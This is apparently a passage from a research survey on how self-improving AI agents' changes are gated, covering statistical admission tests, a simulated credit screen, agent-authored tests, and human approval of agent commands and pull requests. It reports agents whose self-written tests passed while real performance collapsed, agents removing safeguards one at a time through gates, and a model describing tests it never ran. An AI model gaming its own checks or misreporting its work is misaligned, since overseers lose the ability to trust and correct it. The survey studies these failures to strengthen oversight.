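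The significance test applies to one edit at a time. If an agent proposes 100 useless edits, a gate with a 5% threshold will let through up to five on average. Wang and colleagues also reuse the same validation tasks for every decision, and acknowledge that their method does not control errors that build up over a series of edits.

Large groups of tasks can also outweigh small ones in an average. *ESCROW* (2026), which maintains agents for company workflows, therefore sets a floor for each category of task. A new version must keep nearly all of the baseline's pass rate in every category, so better handling of expense claims can't make up for worse handling of leave requests. Because running every old case each time would be slow, the gate runs a sample. The floor holds exactly for the sampled cases, but the others are protected only because a later round will probably sample them.

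In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured how much of a skill's gain carries over to new tasks by hiding the test tasks until each system had chosen its final skill. Of 21 skills that had improved on the training tasks, five kept the whole gain on the hidden ones, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none.

Two edits from one run show that the training score can be a poor guide to the test score. The first edit added general checks on files and data. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. The second changed an instruction so that the agent would always create a summary file, not just when one was required. It raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5. These differences amount to only a few tasks each, but the second edit is a recognisable mistake because the agent had turned the solution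 to one task into a rule for all of them.

The self-healing harness's first condition does not guard against an overgeneral rule, because the failure cases match the problem that prompted the rule. The protected cases help only if they include a task that the rule harms.

Having a model read an edit is a poor substitute for running it. Piao and colleagues asked a model to judge skills from their text alone. For finished skills, its ranking agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. It was less reliable on single edits, which are what a gate decides on. The correlation between its predictions and the actual effect of an edit was 0.39 on one benchmark and about zero on another. It judged both edits described above to be harmful.

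### Did the gate make the agents better?

In Tayebati and colleagues' experiment, the average task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but most gains were small, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In those two pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on AppWorld rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (interval for the gain, 0.006 to 0.040), and Claude Sonnet 5's score on the retail tasks rose by 0.032 (0.003 to 0.061). The largest gain, 0.146 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, was measured on ten tasks and has an interval from −0.28 to +0.52.

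Gains in all 16 pairs are harder to attribute to chance than any individual result. But the pairs share tasks and models, and every run used the same random seed. What an agent learns early affects its later mistakes and the rules it then proposes, so another seed could have produced different rules.

The experiment also cannot show that the gate caused the gains, because the agents without the harness received no notices and wrote no rules. The gains might have come from the notices and rules, with the gate contributing little. To isolate the gate, the researchers would have needed a third group of agents whose rules took effect immediately, with everything else the same. They describe this comparison but did not run it.

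Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this sort in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, using agents that trade in a simulated market and revise their own written instructions. One version accepted updates freely, while the other required an improvement and set a limit on regressions. The researchers later tested every candidate update on market episodes that had not been used to decide whether to accept it.

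| Measure | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the gate's tests and the later tests | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates, and the agents that had them ended with higher scores on unseen episodes. This is the best available evidence that a gate is worth having, although it comes from one simulated market with five updates per run. The last row shows that the safeguards did not make the gate any better at distinguishing good updates from bad ones. It did less harm mainly because it accepted far fewer updates, and it also rejected good ones.

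Lin and colleagues describe one such loss, in which an agent needed a new strategy because market conditions had changed. One candidate gained 12.1 points under the new conditions but lost an average of 2.9 on earlier tasks. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks but lost 8.9 under the new conditions. The gate required that fewer than a quarter of the test cases get worse, so it rejected both and left the agent with no saved strategy. Regression tests preserve old behaviour whether or not it is still right, so someone has to remove outdated protected cases.

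The harness was also slow. Tayebati and colleagues put the increase in running time at roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but one of their runs went from 20 to 175 seconds per attempt, nearly nine times as long. Most of the delay came from waiting for the evaluation service after every turn. Total spending rose by 72%, from $177 to $304, of which $93 was for writing and testing repairs. A team could avoid much of the delay by testing rules overnight, but then a rule written during a task could not help with that task.

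### Approved changes that do harm together

A gate that tests one change at a time can approve a set of changes that together make the agent worse. Tayebati and colleagues compared the agents with and without the harness at each stage of a run. Two of the AppWorld runs developed quite differently. The scores in the table show the advantage of using the harness over running the same model without it.

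| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Last quarter | Average active rules, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 | 13 to 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.031 | +0.001 | +0.040 | +0.018 | 10 to 47 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the advantage shrank steadily and became a disadvantage as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The text the model processed per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times the amount for the agent without the harness. The researchers suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention, or that individually sound rules may have given conflicting advice, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

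They conclude that the rules caused harm in combination, since each had passed the gate. That doesn't quite follow, because a rule that passed a test on five sessions, or a forward trial with no protected cases, could still have been harmful by itself. The pattern also wasn't consistent across runs. Of the five runs with this level of detail, three improved over time, and only the decline with GPT-5.6 Luna was statistically significant.

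The harness does have a check on the whole set. It replays every saved case with all active rules in force, and the set fails if any case has dropped by 0.05 or more on any metric. There are three reasons why this check could not register the decline:

- It replays only sessions that the harness had saved after a confirmed failure, while the decline was spread over the whole stream of tasks.
- It looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case. The disadvantage in the last quarter averaged 0.016, which could consist entirely of smaller drops.
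- If the cause was the difficulty of finding the right rule among 70, replaying a stored session may not recreate the search that went wrong.

This kind of growth is common. *SkillZip* (2026) found that skill documents grew to about 5.2 times their original length on average over five rounds of self-improvement on three benchmarks. Individual additions were often useful, but repeated rules and increasingly specific exceptions piled up.

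The harness in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment had no limit on the number of active rules, but a limit can remove skills that an agent may need again. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents kept skills in a store of fixed size and discarded the least-used when it was full. When the tasks moved from geometry to number theory, new skills gradually pushed out the geometry skills, which the agents would have needed if geometry had come up again, even though no single admission was a mistake. The paper proposes merging related skills before adding new ones and protecting skills that have proved useful from deletion. However, a merged skill is a new text that can lose a condition one of the originals contained, so it should go through the gate like any other candidate.

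Zhou and colleagues recommend that admission stay provisional, so that an active update could later be revised, quarantined or retired as evidence comes in. This works against a slow decline only if someone collects the right evidence. The researchers could see the decline with GPT-5.6 Luna only because they had run the same model on the same tasks without any rules. A team that deploys such an agent could periodically do the same on a sample of its ordinary work, and remove the rules if the agent does better without them.

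## Who sets the standard that an automated gate applies?

Somebody chooses the numbers in an automated gate. The self-healing harness, for example, used a 0.05 margin that its developers chose, and every replay verdict depended on it. When people let a gate decide on individual changes, they keep control mainly through its standard: which answers count as correct, how much a change must improve results, and how much damage it may do.

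In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) ran a self-modifying credit-screening agent under several such standards. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the experiment is a simulation with synthetic data. The paper is useful because it reports in detail what passed and what failed under each standard.

### A credit screen when the rule changes

The simulated agent screens alerts for a lender and either flags or clears each case. Each alert concerns a person whose name has produced one of five types of match, including formal designation by an authority, adverse media coverage and political office. The alert also records the chain of companies, one to three layers deep, through which the person holds a stake. Under the original rule, the agent should flag a case if the match is of a type that counts and the person holds at least 25% through the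 first company in the chain.

The supervisor then reinterprets the rule in one of three ways.

| Change | New rule | Repair the harness needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The stake must reach 30, 40 or 50% | A different number |
| Scope | Some media matches, and in the severest version domestic political office, no longer count on their own | Fewer match types |
| Structure | The threshold applies to the effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the chain | A different check |

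The structural change multiplies stakes across layers of ownership, so a person who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a business has an effective stake of 24%. The old check covers only one layer, so adjusting its threshold cannot reproduce the new rule.

In Akhtyamov's design, the model's weights stay fixed and only the harness may change, because a supervisor can review an edit that has a cause and a test attached. The simulation replaces the agent with a deterministic program that applies the harness, with a random error in 2% of cases, and the proposer picks edits at random from a prepared list. Because the simulation contains no language model, the experiment can show whether a gate chooses well among given candidates, but not whether a language model would think of the right repair or what else it might write.

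Alerts arrive in batches of 500. An analyst reviews every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, and so sees all the wrong flags but few of the missed ones. The proposer groups the visible errors and tries small edits to the current check, such as changing a threshold or removing a match type. If the gate admits no edit for a group of errors in three consecutive batches, the proposer may replace the whole check with the other check in a library of two. Akhtyamov put the correct replacement in that library, so people set both the range of possible repairs and the standard for accepting them.

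### The admission rule

The gate compares the deployed harness with the candidate on the same past cases. If wrong flags prompted the proposal, the gate starts with the cases that the agent should clear. Let $n$ be their number, $b$ the number that the candidate puts right, and $c$ the number that it newly gets wrong. The reduction in errors is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

and the candidate must satisfy both

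$$\hat{g} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2} - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}} > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{r}{|C|} \le 0.005.$$

The left-hand condition requires the lower end of the improvement's 95% confidence interval to be above zero, so that the improvement is unlikely to be luck. In the right-hand condition, $C$ is the set of past cases that the deployed harness answers correctly, and $r$ is the number of these that the candidate would get wrong. The candidate may get at most 0.5% of the cases in $C$ wrong, regardless of the kind of error.

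One run under the structural change shows why the gate needs both conditions. The proposer's first edit was to stop treating a formal designation as a reason to flag anyone. Of 4,561 past cases that the agent should clear, the edit corrected 287 and spoiled 4, so $\hat{g} = 283/4561$, or 6.2 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.7-point margin for chance leaves a lower bound of 5.5 points, which is a clear success if the edit is judged on wrong flags alone.

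But the edited harness got 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 past cases that the deployed harness had answered correctly wrong. The limit would have allowed 33. The 864 cases involved designated people with stakes above the threshold, whom the agent would now have cleared. With only 5% of cleared cases under review, most of these mistakes would have gone unnoticed after deployment.

The gate rejected this edit and 20 other small ones. It then rejected four versions of the effective-stake check that had the wrong threshold. The next version had the right threshold.

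| | Stop flagging designations | Check the effective stake |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in wrong flags | 6.2 points | 26.3 points |
| Lower bound of the fall | 5.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Correct cases turned wrong | 864 (12.9%) | 21 (0.31%) |
| Verdict | Rejected | Admitted |

No person looked at either edit. An earlier decision to count missed flags and cap the damage at 0.5% protected the lender. The limit treats all errors alike, which a lender might dispute. It would reject an edit that wrongly flagged 34 harmless applicants but could admit one that cleared 33 designated owners.

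### The same proposer under a weaker standard

Akhtyamov tested each standard in 90 runs, ten for each combination of three kinds of change and three severities. The paper's "no gate" comparison still admits only candidates that reduce the errors visible in the latest batch. Akhtyamov uses this rule to represent how unbounded self-improving systems accept changes. A harmful admission is one that increased errors on an audit set, which is the half of the past cases that the gate never used.

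| Standard | Proposed | Admitted | Harmful admissions | Runs with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule, cases relabelled under the new law | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| Full rule, labels from the old law | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The visible-error check, the weaker standard, looked successful by the measure an operator could see, which was the rate of false alarms. After a scope change of moderate severity, the unrepaired agent wrongly flagged 36.9% of the cases it should have cleared. Both the full rule and the visible-error check reduced this to 2.0%, the same rate as the correct harness. But under the visible-error check, the agent missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% under the full rule. Its false alarms had fallen because it had largely stopped flagging cases. While adapting, it also made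 more errors than the unrepaired agent.

A bad standard can pass a trial in which the proxy happens to match the goal. The visible-error check did well when only the threshold had risen, because the edit that removed the most visible errors was usually also the right repair. The agent missed barely more flags than the correct harness did.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because the gate's cases and the audit cases are alternate items from one stream, labeled by the same rule. A change that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other. Akhtyamov acknowledges this. Better evidence comes from the last 15% of the stream, which neither the proposer nor the gate had used. On those cases, the gated agent matched the correct harness at every low and middle severity.

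The size of the contrast also depends on how often somebody checks cleared cases, and the 5% rate is an assumption. All three legal changes made the old agent flag too much. If the law had become stricter, the old agent would instead have missed cases it should have flagged. The proposer would then have seen few of the errors it needed to suggest a repair, so the gate might have had no repair to admit.

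People could gain speed by no longer approving each change. Akhtyamov compared the gated agent with an engineer who installs the correct harness 2,000 cases after the law changes. In the middling scope setting, the gated agent made 236 avoidable errors during the adaptation period, compared with 455 when waiting for the engineer. In the hardest structural setting, waiting for the engineer led to fewer errors, 408 compared with the gated agent's 500. The 2,000-case delay is also an assumption, and a faster engineer would outperform the agent more often.

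### Labels from the old rule

With labels from the old law, the gate refused all 8,490 candidates, including 470 instances of the exactly correct harness. The gate worked as specified, but the old law required the agent to flag many people whom the new law clears, so the gate counted each correct repair as a set of new mistakes. An operator who watched only for harmful admissions would have found nothing wrong, while the agent kept flagging the wrong people.

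Akhtyamov's remedy is to apply the new rule to the stored facts of every past case. At a real lender, the compliance department would write the supervisor's reinterpretation as code, which would produce the new labels. The agent can then search for a harness edit without help, but people set the standard that the edit must meet. If they encode the law wrongly, the agent will optimise for the wrong labels and its edit will pass the gate.

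Akhtyamov thinks the risk belongs there, because the rule is short and an accountable department writes it. This argument is convincing for a rule about percentages, but less so for a requirement to treat customers fairly, which no department can reduce to a few lines of code. Relabelling also requires the right facts. For example, a lender that had stored only the first stake in each chain could not calculate effective stakes for its old cases.

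When the law changes, it is unsafe to relabel only the cases that seem to be affected. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) explains why for a model's training examples, and the same reasoning applies to a gate's test cases. If an organisation records which clauses each label depends on, it can recheck the linked labels when a clause changes. But if someone forgot to record a link, the records will not show that it is missing.

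Salas tested this with six invented policy amendments and 80 labelled examples. Of the 480 pairings of an amendment with an example, 40 had outdated labels. When the links were complete, following them selected 56 pairings, including all 40 outdated ones. Rechecking everything in the amended document would have meant checking 120. With one important link missing per amendment, the search found only 34 of the 40. The six resulting packages still passed every check of their files and records, and only an independent recheck of all the labels found the remaining errors. The links are useful for choosing which labels to recheck first, but following them all doesn't guarantee that every outdated label has been found.

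This is also a small synthetic study, but the argument about missing links doesn't depend on its numbers. Where the rule is executable, as in the credit simulation, rechecking everything takes few resources.

### How much damage to tolerate

Akhtyamov's gate also failed by rejecting the correct repair because of the 0.5% limit. In the hardest structural setting, the agent recovered in only five of ten runs, and the gate rejected the exactly correct harness 24 times. Wrong flags still averaged 18.1% across the ten runs.

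The limit cannot be zero, because the agent makes random errors. In the simulation, each past case keeps the same random error across versions of the harness. Where the old check gives the wrong answer, a random error occasionally flips it to the right one, and the case counts as correct. Once a better check gives the right answer, the same error flips it to the wrong one. The gate then records damage, although the old harness was right only by accident.

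Such cases become more common the more the old harness gets wrong. If $d$ is the share of past cases in which the old and new checks disagree, and the new check is always right, the apparent damage is on average

$$\frac{0.02\,d}{0.98\,(1-d) + 0.02\,d}.$$

This exceeds 0.5% when $d$ reaches about 20%. Akhtyamov's error rates imply that $d$ is roughly 21% in the hardest structural setting and 15% in the middle one, where the gate always let the correct repair through. The most severe scope change altered even more verdicts, but the agent could make that repair one match type at a time. A fixed limit therefore favours gradual edits and is most likely to block a complete replacement of the harness when the old one most needs replacing.

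Doubling the limit from 0.5% to 1% let the agent recover in all ten runs. The gate admitted no harmful changes at either limit, so the experiment shows the benefit of a looser limit but not the added risk. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the number of random errors that a candidate's changes are expected to produce. Until that is done, setting the limit is a policy choice between blocking some good changes and admitting some bad ones.

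A better gate can reduce both kinds of error, but it can't always eliminate them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if candidates may be any program, no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

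Few real candidates are so perverse, and Akhtyamov's gate failed because of ordinary noise. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantee becomes possible again if the gate evaluates only a limited number of candidates on a limited test. But the guarantee then covers only the test score, which can rise with each accepted update in a series while real performance falls.

Akhtyamov's limit and 95% test apply to each change separately, so several admitted changes could each do the maximum allowed damage, and changes that pass by luck can accumulate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead sets a standard for the whole run. Someone decides in advance how large a loss makes an update unacceptable and what proportion of the accepted updates may, on average, be unacceptable. Each test uses up part of that allowed proportion, and a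 lenient test uses more than a strict one.

The system lets a language model influence the standard within limits. Before each test, the model reads the proposal and the results of earlier rounds, then recommends using more or less of the remaining budget. A promising candidate can therefore face an easier test, but this leaves less budget for later candidates, and the model can't increase the total. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 2.78% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any higher score. The formal guarantee holds only if the system corrects sufficiently for reusing the same validation tasks, and someone must also choose how strong that correction is.

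Researchers often pick such numbers by trying several and keeping those that perform best. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tuned the three settings of their paired test on held-out data. This method is reasonable when the goal is a benchmark score, but a lender could not use it to decide how many designated people it may wrongly clear, because that limit depends on the harm and the law.

### Could the agent write the standard?

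Writing tests is slow, and an agent that can rewrite its own harness could also write the tests for it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models each spend ten rounds rewriting both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests for that program. The researchers then measured the programs' real scores in conditions that the models never saw. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than random button presses.

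Forbidding the models to weaken their tests did not help, and on the game Breakout four of six models did worse with this restriction than without it. A model can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations. Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one, and the model learned only whether the new program had passed. All six models ended with higher average scores on Breakout than they had without protection. When the models could also see the audit's scores, five of the six did worse than when they saw only the pass or fail result, and one fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

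The outside standard's share of this gain is less certain. In a smaller trial with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with the hidden audit. A gate that used the agent's own tests, and restored the old version when they failed, reached 13.9, so much of the benefit came from being able to refuse a change at all. The hidden audit also once wrongly accepted a program that scored higher on the audit than the version it replaced but lower in the real conditions (13.8 against 17.6).

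There is a good case for letting some criteria change as an agent improves, because its old failures disappear and new ones emerge, which makes a fixed list of things to look for less useful. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that list after each round. On unseen tasks in five fields, their agent averaged 53.7% with one model, against 49.2% for the best competing method, and 38.0% with another, against 32.7%. But the list only guided the search for repairs. To keep a change, the agent still had to gain more than 0.05 on a fixed set of validation tasks, and it could not change the tasks or the threshold.

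*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score, but the objective can change only between stages of the search. According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), a new evaluator in that system must be validated against held-out correct answers before it replaces the old one. *VeriEvolve* also examines other systems with changeable criteria and finds an outside reference in each, such as a benchmark, a formal verifier or human judgement. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) is stricter and bars the improver from editing its acceptance criteria at all. It also blocks any adoption that rests only on stale tests.

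An agent can therefore help find its own faults and propose better tests, as long as it doesn't control the standard used to judge those tests. In the credit simulation, that standard is the new law as the compliance department has encoded it.

The people who write a standard also decide what it leaves out. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) found that gates let agents delete overlapping safeguards one by one, because the remaining safeguards still prevented any measurable harm. Freezing the safety text stopped the deletions. Akhtyamov's data contain no protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity, so the gate would admit a change that reduced wrong flags overall but concentrated the remaining ones on a single group, provided it stayed within the 0.5% limit. To prevent that, someone would have to record the attribute and set a separate limit for each group, as ESCROW sets a floor for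 each category of task.

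## How reliable is human approval?

An automated gate checks only what its standard covers. A person might notice other problems, which is one reason to require someone's approval before a change takes lasting effect. How much protection this provides depends on how carefully people review what they approve. Researchers have mostly measured that in two related tasks: approving commands that an agent proposes to run and reviewing ordinary pull requests that an agent has written.

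### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or edited a file. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change of default.

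A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures for the overlap give this breakdown:

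| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

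Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it has an interest in this result. It does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't.

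Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The study covered single commands rather than lasting changes to code, so human approval of promotions could be more or less reliable than its figures suggest. People may catch more bad changes when reviewing a pull request, because they have sat down to review it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them while they are trying to do something else. But they may also catch fewer, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous and a bad change to an agent's rules usually looks reasonable.

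### Habit and volume

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. The tester study is better evidence because every swapped command deserved a refusal.

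Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A team that relies on its members' approval should therefore check whether their settings still require it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan resembles a proposed promotion more than a command does, because it describes what the agent will do over many steps. Users may reject plans mostly because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger, but they evidently read them.

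Reviews of pull requests show a milder form of habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell over this period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

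Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents had improved and deserved some of the extra approvals. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approvals rose with experience, but the comments did not show the expected lower-effort language. Even the later reviews ended in approval only about a third of the time, far below 97%.

Human review of agent-written code has become more common, which seems to contradict habituation. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agent-written pull requests that people merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written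 code. These findings are compatible with Yu and colleagues' result if more changes now get some review while experienced reviewers look less closely at each one.

Seeing harmless proposals habituates reviewers, and the queue of proposals still waiting adds pressure. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait between opening a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to longer queues. Agarwal and colleagues studied how practitioners think agents affect review by coding 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, with language models doing the initial coding. A common account is that agents produce more code than reviewers can read, so reviewers skim, and the tedium then makes them less willing to review carefully. Agarwal and colleagues say this theory is built from opinions, and the tester study cannot confirm it because long sessions cause both habituation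 and tiredness, whose effects the study cannot separate.

### The agent's own account of its work

An agent usually submits its code with a description of what it did and why. A reviewer who reads the description first may judge the code against the agent's stated intention instead of the actual requirement. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this dependence on initial information.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI that identifies anchoring as a weakness in how AI laboratories review agent-written code. The analysis also describes a slower form of anchoring, in which reviewers come to treat the code, tests and documentation that agents add to a repository as normal, so an agent's consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should catch it. The researchers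 worked from public descriptions of three companies' procedures and did not measure any reviewers, so they show how anchoring could happen but not how often it does.

Practitioners report something similar about the code itself. One, quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Agents also give reviewers few reasons to be suspicious. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users' sessions with coding agents, found that the agents rarely signal uncertainty.

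Reviewers who ignore the agent's account, though, can miss information that the diff lacks. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested AI reviewers on changes that left out required behaviour. A diff doesn't show what is missing, and one small model that saw only the diff accepted all nine such changes. The coding agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 deliberately inserted omissions. But the usefulness of such reports depends on the agent being honest and accurate, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's model had described six successful tests that it never ran.

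### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks because of a visible fault in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

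Participants usually noticed the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a reviewer's confidence is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

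The participants did not simply skip the checking. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example could not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

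The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so these rates apply to these particular defects and not to human review in general. The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, while a reviewer of a real harness has to understand far more code.

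### What a person can add

*The End of Code Review* (2026) uses weaknesses like these to argue that teams should stop asking people to review agent-written code. Human capacity to review code does not grow with the agents' output, and reading a diff is a poor way for a person to find its errors. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code, and that people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

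The results above support that proposal quite well for finding coding errors, but an approver also has to know what the change is for, and that information is often missing from both the change and the request that led to it. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classified about 200 bugs from each of two models. Most were visible in a plain-language description of what the code did. Of these, 44–47% arose because the request had left something open and the model had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For instance, it might filter out records that the user wanted to keep. A second model given only the same request has no more information about which guess is right.

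*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers focus on defects and code improvements, while people more often ask for clarification, discuss testing and share knowledge about the project.

A person can also reject a change that works. Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a rule not to mention refunds unless the customer asks. Conversations get shorter, every test passes, and the diff contains no errors. A manager can still reject the rule because the company doesn't want to treat its customers that way.

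The remaining argument for human approval is that an organisation can hold a person responsible, asking them for reasons and disciplining them if they were careless. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection say that reviewers read more carefully when they cannot blame the AI afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a final approval step does not ensure careful review, because people can remain formally responsible for code they cannot evaluate. One of their participants accepted code without understanding all of it, because the output looked right and the tests passed. Holding that participant responsible would not have made the code safer.

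These are reasons to involve people in decisions about purpose and consequences, but they don't rule out leaving most of the search for coding errors to tests and other models.

### May the person who prompted the agent approve its work?

The person who asked for a change usually knows best what it was meant to do. Under a strict definition, the proposer is the model that wrote the candidate, so a developer who prompts an agent and approves the result would satisfy separation of duties.

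One person often handles the whole review. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests that three coding agents wrote between May and July 2025. They came from 2,361 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Raida calculated that the same person both reviewed the work and committed code in 78.9% of the pull requests. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and no human committed anything. The remaining 11.3% involved two or more people.

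The data do not include who prompted the agent, so it is unclear how many of these people approved work they had requested. Raida counts a commit as a person's unless its record contains an agent's name or a similar marker, so the people counted as having committed code may include some whose agents committed under their names. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found commits from a reviewer in only 28. In 288 (79.1%), they found no exchange with the agent and no changes by the reviewer, though some of those reviewers may have read the code and found nothing to correct.

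The study also cannot show whether a second reviewer would have helped. Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*) that projects merged 81.2% of single-reviewer pull requests and 80.3% of those with several people. But the merge rate measures only how often people accepted a change, and the dataset has no information on later bugs or reverted changes.

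How researchers classify the developer who prompted the agent can reverse their results. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, against a comparable figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author.

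There are good reasons to count the prompter as an author. Someone who forgot a requirement in the request is likely to forget it again when reading the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which people working on agent-written pull requests were often steering the agent, which helps produce the change but doesn't independently check it. The prompter also wants the task finished. Separation of duties is meant to stop deliberate abuse as well as mistakes. If prompters could approve the code they request, a dishonest developer could ask an agent to write a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, and then approve it without involving anyone else.

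*Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a pull request does not count toward the required number. That person can still record an approval, which they could not do during an earlier preview.

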